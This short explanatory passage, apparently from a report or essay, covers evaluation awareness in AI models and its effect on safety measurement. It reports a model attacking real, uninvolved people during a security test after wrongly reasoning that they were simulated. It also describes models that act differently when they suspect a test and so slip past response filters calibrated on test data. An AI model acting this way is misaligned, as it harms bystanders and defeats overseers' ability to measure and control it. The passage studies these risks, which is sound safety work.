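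Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts contained signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

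A model that thinks it is being tested may behave either better or worse, so the direction of the effect is hard to guess. During a security evaluation in July 2026, the earlier Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

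A filter that checks every response works the same way whether or not the model suspects a test, so its guarantee about scores holds even if the model behaves differently during tests. But if the developer measured the cost model's miss rate on responses written during tests, that rate may be too low for ordinary use, where the model might hide harmful content better or produce different kinds of it. This can happen even though every score stays within the budget.
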